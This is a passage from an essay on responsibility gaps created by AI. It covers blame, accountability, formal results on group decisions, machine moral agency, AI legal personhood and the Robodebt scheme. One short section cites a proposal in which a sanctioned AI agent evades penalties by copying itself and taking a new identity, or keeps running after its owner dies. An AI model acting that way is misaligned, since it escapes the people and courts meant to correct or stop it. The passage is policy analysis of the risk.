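Sparrow's argument depends heavily on his premise that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. His own comparison with child soldiers puts this in doubt. Child soldiers are too independent for their commanders to control fully, but too young to bear full responsibility. Still, a commander who sends children into battle is plainly to blame for sending them and for the kind of killing that is likely to follow, even if the commander chose none of the victims.

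Sparrow also argued that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. That is mostly a demand for answerability, which an officer can meet without being to blame.

### Four gaps and a desire to punish

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) objected that Matthias and Sparrow had described only one kind of gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci called it a culpability gap, meaning that nobody deserves blame for a harm, and traced it to the problem of many hands as well as to learning. When a self-driving car crashes, the driver, the carmaker, two software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system and several regulators may all have played a part, and each may have a fair excuse. For the benefits queue, the list could include the vendor, the office and every agency whose records feed the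 system.

Their other three gaps can open even if somebody is to blame, and even with software that never learns.

A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system and can't explain the diagnosis to the patient. The doctor may have been right to trust the system, so the gap can exist even when the doctor isn't to blame. The same is true of a caseworker who tells the family that their application has moved down the queue but doesn't know why.

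A public accountability gap arises when a public body can't explain itself to a forum such as a court or parliament. One cause is that discretion shifts from caseworkers to programmers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci pointed out that outsiders rarely examine the programmers' work. They also cited Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who couldn't or wouldn't say why the systems they ran for American states had made mistakes about welfare benefits.

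The last is an active responsibility gap, which concerns duties to prevent harm. The people who design or use a system may not realise they have these duties, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil them. In the benefits office, a project manager whose only target is the average wait might sincerely believe that hardship is the caseworkers' concern. This gap arises before the others, and it may be the easiest to close, since the office can make keeping to a maximum wait part of the manager's job.

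A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Compensation would help the family pay their rent, but they still wouldn't know why they had waited. Software with explainable rankings would help the caseworker, but it wouldn't require the office to appear before a parliamentary committee.

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) distinguished compensating victims from punishing wrongdoers, which legal writers had tended to treat together. Compensation is fairly easy to arrange, for example through strict liability or an insurance fund. Punishment is harder, because on the usual view people deserve it only for harm they caused intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence.

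Danaher argued that people want to punish someone even when no one is to blame. He cited experiments in which people spent their own money to punish those who broke a group's rules. He also cited research by Carlsmith and Darley, who found that people set punishments by how much blame they think an offender deserves, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Danaher expected robots to cause more harm as they do more, and people to look for a culprit but often find no one who deserves punishment. He called this mismatch the retribution gap.

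A strict believer in deserved punishment could reply that nothing is missing, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepted this, but thought the unmet desire to punish was dangerous. People might punish a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that never seems to find anyone guilty. He also considered making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. The precedent is awkward because, after the Second World War, the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes by his soldiers, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about them.

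Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), replied with a debunking argument, which casts doubt on a moral intuition by examining its origin. If retributive intuitions are unreliable, having no one to punish is no moral loss. But people who read such an argument may still want someone to blame, so it does little to reduce the danger of scapegoating.

### Somebody switched it on

The obvious reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that people decide to put machines to work. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), who argued that responsibility gaps can sometimes be welcome, gave the example of a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who gets financial aid. The system is too complex for the government to anticipate everything it will do. Some philosophers say that blame for its mistakes traces back to the decision to use it. In the same way, a drunk driver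 may have no control of the car at the moment of the crash but is to blame because they chose to drink.

This works well if the office knew the risks. Suppose the vendor warned that the queueing system might develop behavior nobody could predict, and the manager launched it without a maximum wait or any monitoring. The manager didn't foresee the trouble with foreign documents, but did know that some applicants might wait far too long for no good reason, which is what happened. The system's unpredictability makes the manager more to blame, because it was a reason for caution.

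The blame may still seem too small for the harm. Danaher pointed out that large teams build complex systems, and each member's share of the blame may be slight. Dozens of slightly careless people could then cause a serious harm, though none of them deserves a serious penalty.

Suppose instead that everyone was careful. The office ran simulations, capped waits at 60 days and checked every month whether some groups waited longer than others. Then another agency changed the layout of a certificate, with no reason to think anyone's software depended on it. The queueing system read the new certificates as blank and set aside 40 applications. Staff noticed within a week, but by then some of the families had missed a rent payment. The harm can still be traced to the decision to use the system, but that decision was reasonable, so no one is to blame.

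In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) denied that cases like this leave a gap in responsibility. In their view, either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers, regulators or others are indirectly to blame for it. If nobody were indirectly to blame for what happened to the 40 applications, it would be an accident, like a storm bringing down a tree.

Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a gap. Mainz and colleagues quote a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, under which a gap exists when something that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same would have been. The last condition rules out many supposed gaps. A caseworker who misread an unfamiliar certificate would probably have a good excuse, so the 40 applications don't count as a gap.

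A harder case is one where the system learned to move back applicants from one ethnic group, through a combination of details that no available test would have picked up. A caseworker who did this out of prejudice would be to blame, which suggests a gap, but one who followed the same pattern without realising its effect might not be, which suggests an accident. The definition leaves open which caseworker to compare the system with. The word "fully" in the definition also matters, because if a manager who knowingly took a risk is only partly responsible for the result, there is a gap even in the case where the reply worked best.

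Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denied that technology creates a gap and argued that ordinary practices of responsibility can adapt to it. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, he proposed a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. That suits the 40 families, because the office can explain what happened, cover their losses and fix the software without finding someone to blame. It is less satisfying for an applicant who wants to know whether somebody wronged her, and it works only if the office does these things.

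According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepted that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denied that the gaps need be a problem. Champagne objected that an unproblematic responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. He may be right about the wording, since "gap" implies that something is missing. But Königs could drop the word and still hold that no one is to blame for some harms, and that society can live with them.

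Society already accepts some harm for which nobody is to blame, as Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller pointed out in a reply to Sparrow that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. A bridge can collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that risk if it is as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agreed that some of these culpability gaps are acceptable, but replied that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of care. Engineers have long-established standards for bridges, but what counts as reasonable care with AI is still unsettled, so nobody can say whether the benefits office took it.

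Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the debate about blame distracts from a more important problem, which is that a machine may expose people to more risk than is morally acceptable. They call this a control gap. In *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks later defined it as a mismatch between the control an agent exercises and the moral control it should have or imitate. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposed splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

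Asking about risk instead of blame is useful for a public body, because it can act on a risk before anyone gets hurt. But an office is still to blame if it runs a system it knows to be too risky. It is arguably also to blame if it can't estimate the risk but uses the system anyway on people who need the money for rent. So no one is to blame for a harm only when the people involved had good grounds to think they understood the system but were wrong. Such cases exist, but each can serve as an excuse only for a while. Once other offices have heard about the certificates, it is careless not to test for changed forms.

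### Three officials, two questions

Groups of people can also produce decisions that nobody seems responsible for, even when no machine is involved and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three officials may stop a claimant's benefit only if they find both that she had income she didn't declare (A) and that she knew she had to declare it (B). They decide each question by majority vote.

| | A: undeclared income? | B: knew the rule? | Stop the benefit? |
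|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three officials accept A and two accept B, so the panel stops the benefit, even though two of the three think it should continue. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. With three questions, the panel can stop a benefit that all three officials want to continue. This happens if each official answers no to a different question and yes to the other two, because every question then passes by two votes to one.

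Official 1 can say that she cast only one of the three votes, and Officials 2 and 3 can say that they thought the benefit should continue. All three answered honestly. Either Official 2 or Official 3 could have saved the benefit, but only by giving an answer they believed to be false. Official 2, for example, would have had to deny that the claimant had undeclared income.

If the panel voted directly on whether to stop the benefit, the benefit would continue by two votes to one. But if anyone asked for reasons, the panel would have to report that a majority believed A, a majority believed B, and it had still not stopped the benefit, which the rule allows when both are true. The outcome would match the officials' votes, but the panel could no longer explain it coherently.

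According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees counted people as responsible for an outcome if they didn't take the action most effective in preventing it. They proved that, under this definition, a procedure of this sort can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different parts of a decision, only if it is a dictatorship. In the benefits case, one official would have to decide everything.

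### What the proofs establish

Under Jiang and Naumov's stricter definition, a person is responsible for a bad outcome if they could have prevented it whatever the others did. When the three officials vote at the same time, any two can outvote the third on both questions, so none of them meets this definition and there is a responsibility gap.

Having the officials vote in turn can close this gap in responsibility. Suppose they vote in the order of the table and each hears the earlier votes. When Official 3 votes, A has already passed and B is tied. He could have guaranteed that the benefit continued by voting no on B, but neither of the others could have guaranteed it. Official 3 is therefore the only one responsible, although he thinks the benefit should continue and answered honestly.

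Another example also shows that the definition doesn't measure blame. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the crash, by driving on. Under their definition, he was responsible for the crash, although he was trying to obey the law.

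Having people decide in turn doesn't always ensure that one of them could have prevented the harm. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if a board and then the governor support it. If the board turns down a prisoner who later proves to be innocent, neither could have guaranteed his survival alone, because the governor couldn't overrule the board and might have refused clemency even if the board had agreed. The same problem would arise if the governor decided first and refused.

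*Higher-Order Responsibility* assigns responsibility in such cases to whoever could have prevented the gap. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have had the power to save the prisoner and would have been responsible for failing to. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews, where the assigned reviewer is responsible or, if there was none, the person who should have assigned one.

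Jiang and Naumov proved that if a group of *n* people decide in turn, someone is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*. The reasoning works backwards from the last person, who is responsible if they could have prevented the outcome. If they couldn't, their choice made no difference, and the next step is to check whether the person before them could have avoided leaving things in that state, and so on. If nobody later in the line is responsible, the first person must have been able to avoid the problem, unless the bad outcome was inevitable from the start.

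The result assumes that each person acts once, in a fixed order, and knows every earlier choice. It also assumes that everyone's options are known and that a formula specifies which combinations of choices are unacceptable. Under those conditions, someone in the chain from legislature to manager to caseworker would always be responsible for a harm. But Matthias's argument was about people who can't know which choices will lead to harm, and the theorem assumes that they can.

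It can also be hard to find out whether a procedure has a gap. Showing that it has none means checking that for every combination of choices with a bad outcome, there is someone with an action that would have prevented that outcome whatever the people after them did. Computer scientists classify problems by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is". This one has three levels ("for every", "there is", "for every"), and Jiang and Naumov proved that it is among the hardest in its class (Π₃-complete). Each higher order of responsibility adds two more levels, so the problem for order *d* is Π₂*d*₊₁-complete.

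They also studied diffusion of responsibility, in which several people are responsible at once and can blame one another. Checking that a procedure never allows diffusion is easier than checking that it has no gaps (it is Π₂-complete). Surprisingly, so is checking that it has neither gaps nor diffusion. The difficulty doesn't matter for a panel of three, because anyone can write out all the possibilities. For large organisations with many interlocking decisions, probably no method of checking is both general and fast.

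Tibebu and Shemtaga proved a result that seems to point the other way. They modelled groups of people and AI agents that influence one another in a loop, and set four requirements for assigning responsibility to individuals:

- Only those who contributed to an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's responsibility can exceed what they were able to predict.
- At least one individual must have a substantial share.
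- The shares must add up to the whole.

Above a certain level of machine autonomy, no assignment of responsibility can meet all four requirements, and more oversight or auditing doesn't help unless the machines also become less autonomous. Below that level, workable assignments exist. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed this on 3,000 simulated groups, but the simulations test the mathematics and can't show whether any real agency is above that level.

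The theorem gives Matthias's argument a precise form. If responsibility can't exceed foresight, and machines reduce what everyone can foresee, then at some point the shares of responsibility no longer add up to the whole. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who say that some harms are blameless, reject the demand that the shares always add up. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it, arguing that unassigned responsibility leaves a gap in governance. That is a good reason to require someone to always explain a decision and pay for the damage, but a weaker reason to insist that someone must always be to blame.

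## Can only humans bear responsibility?

If no person is to blame for a harm, the system that caused it may seem to be the only thing left to hold responsible. For example, if the benefits office's queueing system learned to move applications from one ethnic group further back in the queue, could the system itself be responsible?

Companies, cities and governments can bear legal responsibility as well as individual humans, and a court can order them to pay compensation. But they are made up of people, who make the decisions and feel the effects of the court's order. It is harder to say whether something with no people in it could be responsible, and the answer may differ for blame and for legal liability. Whether a machine can deserve blame depends on what it can do and perhaps on what it can feel, but legislatures and courts decide whether it is liable, and they have already treated ships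 and rivers as legal persons. A legislature could make AI liable for damage even if AI can never deserve blame.

### Feeling

Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but experiences nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asked whether such a creature could be to blame for what it does, and compared it to the algorithms that now take over tasks from people. In outline, the argument runs:

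1. Only a being that can act for moral reasons can deserve blame.
2. To act for a moral reason, such as that something would hurt someone, a being must understand what it means to be hurt, and must care.
3. Only a being that has itself felt pleasure or pain can understand and care in this way.
4. AI systems feel nothing.
5. So AI systems can't deserve blame.

Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The robot has never had aching arms, so the person's discomfort gives it no reason to help, and it only follows an instruction. Véliz thinks a being must have felt some pain to sympathise with others, though it doesn't need to have felt every kind, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

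The best reply is that understanding doesn't require feeling. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) broke moral understanding down into abilities, such as following an explanation of why something is wrong, putting it in one's own words and applying it to a new case. None of these obviously depends on feeling anything. People also understand harms that they can't imagine from the inside. They can know why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody knows what it is like to be one. Semler imagined a zombie that has injured someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler then asked what more it would need to be responsible.

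Véliz could answer that everyone who worries about octopuses has felt some pain, which is all the argument requires. Semler acknowledged this difficulty, admitting that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness and that it is partly speculative to claim something could. The evidence from psychopaths is also inconclusive. Véliz argued that they can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, but fail to appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. Semler replied that they may understand morality perfectly well and just be bad moral agents. Courts lean towards Semler's view, since they generally don't accept psychopathy as a form of insanity.

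One of Véliz's supporting points, made in 2021, is that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it. That was reasonable then, but a language model now often changes its answer when a user argues with it. Véliz could still say that the model responds to the words and not to the reason, though the two sides can no longer settle this by watching what the system does.

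### Punishment

Another argument is that a machine can't be responsible for a wrong because it can't be punished. On this view, being responsible means being a fit target for punishment, punishment must take away something the wrongdoer cares about, and a machine cares about nothing. Sparrow relied on this argument when he ruled out blaming the autonomous aircraft. Véliz called punishing robots "mere staging", because locking a robot in a cell takes nothing from it unless it values its freedom.

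Responsibility and punishment are probably not so closely linked. A murderer who didn't mind prison or death would still be to blame, and penalties have purposes other than making wrongdoers suffer. *Between Hammer and Terminator* (Sileno and Zurek, 2023) says that blame can guide behaviour only if it affects whoever receives it. But it notes that engineers already train some systems with numerical rewards and penalties, which work as a very simplified version of pleasure and pain.

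*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, went further and proposed ways to sanction AI agents. A court or registry could seize an agent's money, cut off its network access or withdraw its permission to trade. Such sanctions might deter other agents, correct the one at fault or take it out of service, and might also satisfy people's wish to see justice done. But an agent facing a sanction could copy itself and obtain a new identity, much as a dishonest director leaves a company's debts behind by starting another company. Leibo and colleagues therefore wanted registered identities that are hard to discard.

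If this worked, it would answer the argument as it applies to penalties meant to change behaviour, but not as it applies to punishment that a wrongdoer deserves. Raising the penalty until the queueing system stops moving one group's applications back is more like adjusting a thermostat than sentencing an offender, and a family that had already lost its home might feel that nobody had been punished.

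### Conscience

In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV treats feeling as one of several things AI lacks. He writes that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and don't know from within what love, work or responsibility mean. They also have no moral conscience, because they don't judge good and evil. People gain wisdom through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity, whereas a machine's "learning" is statistical adaptation to data and feedback. As an argument about blame, this has two premises: responsibility requires a conscience, and a conscience can only grow in a life shared with other people. On these premises, AI can't be responsible because it has no such life.

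One of Leo's reasons for saying that AI systems have no conscience is that they don't "bear responsibility for consequences." Using their lack of conscience to prove that they aren't responsible would therefore be circular. The argument has to rest instead on the claim that AI can't judge good and evil.

One objection to that claim is that it confuses how people acquire moral judgement with what moral judgement is. Semler observed that people may see that someone is in pain, hear about it from somebody else or work it out, and what matters is that they find out. Feelings such as fear and self-interest can also mislead them. Leo makes the claim harder to defend by warning, in his preceding paragraph, that statements about AI quickly go out of date and that the internal workings of these systems are still unknown. If nobody knows how a system works, it is hard to be sure that it understands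 nothing.

Leo also says that AI lacks a spiritual perspective, and no test of a machine's behaviour could show otherwise. This may be decisive for readers who share his view of the human person, but for others the argument from conscience adds little to the argument from feeling.

Sileno and Zurek made a more modest distinction that is useful in a public office. A machine can apply moral standards without choosing them. The benefits office's system might apply a definition of hardship well, but people chose that definition and can change it. They remain responsible for it whether or not the machine has a conscience.

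### Intention and origin

In *Computer systems* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Johnson compared computers with what philosophers usually require for an action. An agent must have mental states, including an intention to act, and those states must cause it to do something that affects someone who can be harmed or helped. Computers have internal states that cause outward effects, and those effects can harm people. But Johnson held that computers have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would lack intentions that arise from freedom.

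Johnson illustrated the role of freedom with two people who both believe a woman is about to do something terrible and want to stop her. One shoots her, and the other doesn't. Their beliefs and desires are the same, so on this account the difference is that one freely formed an intention to act.

Johnson admitted that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" and that nobody can know whether an unpredictable computer has something like it. That is a reason to leave the question open, but Johnson concluded that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Many philosophers think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine their choices, and would not require a machine to have a kind of freedom that humans may lack. Semler argued that an intention can be just a plan for reaching a goal, which a system could have without inner experience.

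The other half of Johnson's argument, about where machines come from, is stronger. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off. Johnson said the same of a program that learns new ways to break into computers. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but they took that risk, and the program acts together with them.

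Parents make and raise their children, who can still become responsible for what they do. So Johnson's point about origins doesn't rule out a future machine sharing the blame. But it does show that blaming the machine wouldn't clear the people who built it and put it to use. Even if the queueing system were somehow to blame for discrimination, investigators would still have to ask why the office rewarded it only for short average waits.

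### Standing in a community

Responsibility also involves other people, who can demand an explanation and decide whether to accept it. Véliz, following the philosopher Gary Watson, described accountable beings as answerable to others for how they live. Such beings recognise other people's claims and can be blamed for ignoring them. If only members of a community can take part in this exchange, and machines are not members, machines can't be responsible. Someone whose parked car was hit by a delivery robot would ask the delivery company for an explanation, even if the robot could talk.

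Leibo and colleagues reply that communities decide who their members are. They treat personhood as a status that people confer, and they think no fact about consciousness or rationality settles who should have it. In 2017, for example, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person after more than a century of struggle by local Māori, who regard it as an ancestor. Nobody had to show that the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues also imagine a family that has talked for decades to an AI system built from a grandmother's diaries and messages, and whose younger members come to feel they owe the system care.

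People can have duties towards the Whanganui River even though it can't answer for what it does, such as flooding. Affection is also a poor guide to membership. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their units' robots names and promotions, and took risks to protect them, although they knew the robots couldn't suffer. Leibo and colleagues warn that companies have commercial reasons to encourage such attachments.

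A better test is whether a system can give its real reasons and change its conduct when someone shows that those reasons were bad. Language models don't reliably pass this test, because their explanations may not match how they reached a result. This is a reason not to accept them as answerable now, but it doesn't show that no machine ever could be.

### Accountable but not to blame

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a kind of moral accountability that does not require a mind. According to Véliz, who quotes them, they called an agent morally accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be morally responsible as well, the agent "needs to show the right intentional states". They counted artificial systems as agents partly because such systems can change their own state without anyone prompting them directly. On this view, a machine could be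 accountable for harm without understanding it or deserving blame.

A practical advantage of this is that investigators at the benefits office could identify the queueing system as the source of the discrimination, and switch it off or correct it, without first finding a guilty person. A culture of blame can delay such repairs because it gives staff a reason to hide what they know.

Véliz objected that a tornado also needs no human help, and that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent while refusing to judge it as one. Floridi and Sanders can accept that their machines deserve no blame, since that is what they argue. The greater problem is that they use "accountable" to mean little more than having caused an outcome. By their definition, an official could correctly tell a parliamentary committee that the system was accountable without explaining the outcome.

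### Companies and states

Companies and governments are the best evidence that responsibility isn't limited to humans. In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) argued that some organised groups are themselves moral agents, and that their responsibility can't be fully divided among their members. The panel that stopped a benefit against the view of two of its three members makes this plausible, because the decision belonged to the panel in a way that it didn't belong to any one member. List thought this supported holding companies liable in civil and even criminal law, and that it could close some responsibility gaps.

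List and Philip Pettit had earlier set three conditions for holding a group responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. None mentions biology or feelings. List (2021) therefore tentatively suggested that some AI systems might also come to meet them.

The comparison with companies is weaker when we consider how they answer for what they do. A company has assets, so a court can make it pay. It has officers who can be questioned in court and can change its policy. A fine costs its shareholders money, and its directors may lose their jobs, so people inside the company have a reason to prevent the next offence. Taxpayers pay a government's fines, but its ministers must explain themselves to parliament. An AI system has none of this unless people supply it. Someone could open a bank account for it and appoint a representative,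 but the money and the explanations would still come from people.

Companies also don't disprove the argument from feeling. Semler pointed out that a company's members are conscious even though the company isn't, so Véliz could say that a company understands harm because its employees do. Companies and governments show that something other than a human being can bear responsibility, but humans are involved in both cases.

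List proposed that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or if someone else has agreed to take on liability for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that moral agency is too demanding a condition because it is technically difficult to achieve and regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement can fill a gap in liability only by relying on existing rules about group responsibility, so AI needs no special rules. For a benefits office, the agreement is the more useful half of List's proposal, because the office and its vendor could settle in advance who pays for the system's mistakes without deciding whether the system is a moral agent.

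### A legal person with an empty account

The argument from incentives grants that a legislature can make a machine a legal person, and denies that it should:

1. A legal person owes its own debts, so it can protect the people behind it from having to pay them.
2. A machine has only the money that people give it or let it keep.
3. Owners and makers who wanted to avoid paying for harm would give it risky work and little money.
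4. So if machines became legal persons, victims would often have a right to compensation but nobody to collect it from.

An organisation run by people can be legally responsible for debts when the governments behind it are not. Governments set up the International Tin Council to stabilise the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing large debts to banks and metal traders. The English courts decided that the council was a separate legal person and that its creditors had no claim against the governments.

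Leibo and colleagues make the strongest case that non-humans can bear responsibility. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can separate and assign where useful. An AI system could have a duty to pay for damage without having a right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it did. This works even when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, because the court can seize the ship while it is in the harbour.

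They describe an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no one to sue. They consider requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but think this isn't enough, because sponsors die, hide their identity or argue that they couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do. As a backstop, a court could take the agent's money or shut it down.

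For agents whose owner is known, they suggest a fund modelled on the *peculium* of Roman law, money that an owner let an enslaved person use for business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund, and opponents of AI personhood worry about this limit. If an agent with a $50,000 fund wrongly stopped payments to 600 people and each lost $400, the damage would be $240,000, but each person could recover only about $83 from the fund. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would solve this, but a legislature can require the owner to buy insurance without making the agent a person.

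The case for personhood is therefore strongest where no owner can be found, which is rarely true of government. The benefits office and everyone who receives its letters know that the office runs the queueing system. Even when an agent has no owner, the court mainly needs the power to seize and stop it. Calling the agent a person may be a convenient way to provide that power, as with ships, but does not establish whether it deserves blame.

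### What the law says

*Legal Personhood*, an academic study, explains that legal persons are most often understood as beings that hold rights or duties, or can at least hold rights, in some legal system. It lists AI systems, alongside animals and nature, as an emerging category. Legal personhood has not always matched moral standing. Legal systems denied full personhood to women and enslaved people, who were fully capable of moral responsibility, and gave it to companies.

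In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution was not binding, and in October 2020 the Parliament took the opposite position, stating in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems, and none on the systems.

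Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. A 2022 Idaho law bars anyone from granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law stops government bodies from recognising AI, plants, bodies of water, the weather or astronomical objects as legal persons.

House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in September 2025, went further. It proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors, and make owners and users responsible for the harm their systems cause. A legislature can set legal rules like these, but declaring AI systems non-sentient doesn't determine whether they are. Legislators in Missouri have introduced similar proposals.

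A ban on AI personhood also leaves much of the incentives problem in place. It prevents an owner from presenting the software as a separate legal person, but the owner can still run it through a company with little money, because a company is already a legal person. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors would have blocked only one version of this arrangement. To protect victims, a legislature would have to add rules on who pays and how much money or insurance they must have.

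### If machines could feel or fear a fine

Some of these arguments depend on facts about today's machines and would weaken if those facts changed. The most important discoveries would be that an AI system can feel, or that it reliably changes its behaviour to avoid sanctions. A system could do the second without feeling anything.

| Argument | What it supports | If AI could feel | If AI responded to sanctions |
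|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | AI can't deserve blame | Loses a key premise | Unchanged |
| Punishment | AI can't deserve punishment | Much weaker | Weaker for deterrence, unchanged for deserved punishment |
| Conscience | AI can't be morally responsible | Somewhat weaker | Unchanged |
| Intention | AI can't act on its own free intentions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Standing | AI shouldn't count as answerable at present | Unchanged, unless it could also give and weigh reasons | Weaker only if it responded to criticism as well as penalties |
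| Incentives | Legislatures shouldn't make AI a legal person | Unchanged | Weaker if it had enough money and couldn't escape by copying itself |

Feeling alone would not make a machine responsible. A dog feels pain, but when it bites someone, people blame the owner who let it off the lead. Sentience would matter more for how people may treat the machine. List raised the possibility that conscious systems would deserve a stronger moral status, but called this "very hypothetical". If machines did become conscious, punishing one would no longer be just for show, and courts would need to be as careful about punishing the innocent as they are with people. If a system copied itself after doing harm, a judge would have to decide whether every copy deserved the penalty.

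Neither discovery would affect Johnson's point about designers and users. Caseworkers in a benefits office have feelings and can fear losing their jobs, but the office still has to answer for the rules it gives them.

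## Who answered when automated government programmes went wrong?

During the 2010s, automated programmes in Australia, the Netherlands and several American states took money or care from people who were entitled to it. A government office has to answer for its rules, but the people harmed by them may wait years for it to do so. Courts, parliaments and public inquiries later worked out who had made which decisions in these cases, which makes it possible to check whether anybody was responsible.

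### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine their benefit for that fortnight. The Department of Human Services also had access to the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Until 2015, its staff investigated further when the two didn't match. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and contacted the recipient and, if necessary, the employer before demanding any money.

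Under the programme that became known as Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch in income records as evidence of overpayment. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, later described the procedure in an overview reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for any overpayment.

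Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. She stays registered for benefits all year and reports everything correctly. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, so averaging treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights.

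| Per fortnight | While working (13) | While out of work (13) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she lawfully received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | A$100 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$400 |

The software would find that she owed A$5,200, and the department could add a 10% penalty of A$520. In fact she owes nothing.

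No formula could have calculated the right entitlement from the yearly total alone. A man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same total as her, but under these rules he would be entitled to A$2,600 over the year and she to A$6,500. Averaging gives the right amount for him. Officials had used it occasionally before 2015, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady.

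Employees in the department's compliance branch came up with the scheme while under pressure to find savings. In February 2015 the department warned Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, in a brief that the law would have to change. Morrison agreed that officials should develop the proposal. By early March they had written a version for cabinet in which they did not mention averaging, said that no new law was necessary, and falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

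Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In the same year, an analysis by Human Services found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but Human Services went ahead despite it. The same kind of check on old cases would have revealed the 600 wrongful suspensions in the earlier example.

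In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, so managers could expect averaging to be applied to most people. A brief on the pilots never went to Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department. The royal commission could not tell whether this was because she preferred to hear the results orally or because staff were afraid to give her bad news.

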